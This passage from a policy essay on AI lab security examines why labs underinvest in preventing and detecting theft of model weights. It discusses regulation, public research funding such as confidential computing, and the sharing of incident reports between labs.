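Companies sometimes delay models for the sake of safety. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The delay shows that a leading lab can accept a wait of weeks while its competitors continue. It doesn't measure what Anthropic would give up to prevent or detect the theft of its weights, because it was meant partly to strengthen safeguards against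 unauthorised hacking.

### Who should pay for what a lab has no reason to buy

A lab's own losses are only part of L. IAPS argues that private companies are likely to underinvest in security because they do not bear all the losses from a breach, which can also harm national security and competitors. Brundage adds that a hacked company may face no penalty if the public never finds out.

Suppose the lab would bear 20 percent of the loss and others would bear the rest. With r at 0.4, raising D from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 4.8 in total, but only 0.96 of that goes to the lab. If the monitoring costs 2, the lab would lose money by buying it, even though the total savings are more than twice the cost.

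The same calculation applies to prevention, but the commercial case for detection is even weaker. Preventing a theft protects a lab's reputation, but a lab that discovers one may have to tell customers and investors, which could damage its reputation. If it never looks, it can honestly tell them that it knows of no theft.

Several proposals would make labs do more than their commercial interests require. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would include security requirements for weights and a duty to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Unlike voluntary spending,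 a requirement that applies to every American lab wouldn't put any of them behind domestic competitors for complying, though it would still slow them all relative to labs abroad.

Public money makes most sense for tools that many labs could use but none wants to develop alone. IAPS recommends funding research in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious technology projects, with two new programme managers for AI hardware security and physical supply chains. It also suggests challenge prizes and grants for small businesses. Brundage's priorities are confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip processes it, and open-source designs that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Brundage wrote that confidential computing could not yet handle production-size models and needed much more testing. Governments and philanthropists could pay for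 that work, and tax credits could encourage chip companies to speed it up.

Most of these research proposals concern prevention. Detection needs public support mainly for work that a lab cannot do at any price, such as searching for a stolen model that a state keeps private. Governments would have to pay for that intelligence work.

Detection could also help labs learn from one another. The American policy group ARI (2026) calls for the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with more coordination between government and industry, information sharing and security research. IAPS wants labs and governments to share reports of near misses as well as successful attacks. If five labs use the same flawed software, an alarm at one can protect the other four, but the lab that paid for the monitor receives only a fifth of the benefit. It may prefer to keep quiet, since its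 competitors would gain from the warning while it took the blame for the breach. Confidential reporting would reduce the blame, and a legal duty to report would stop each lab from waiting for the others to go first.
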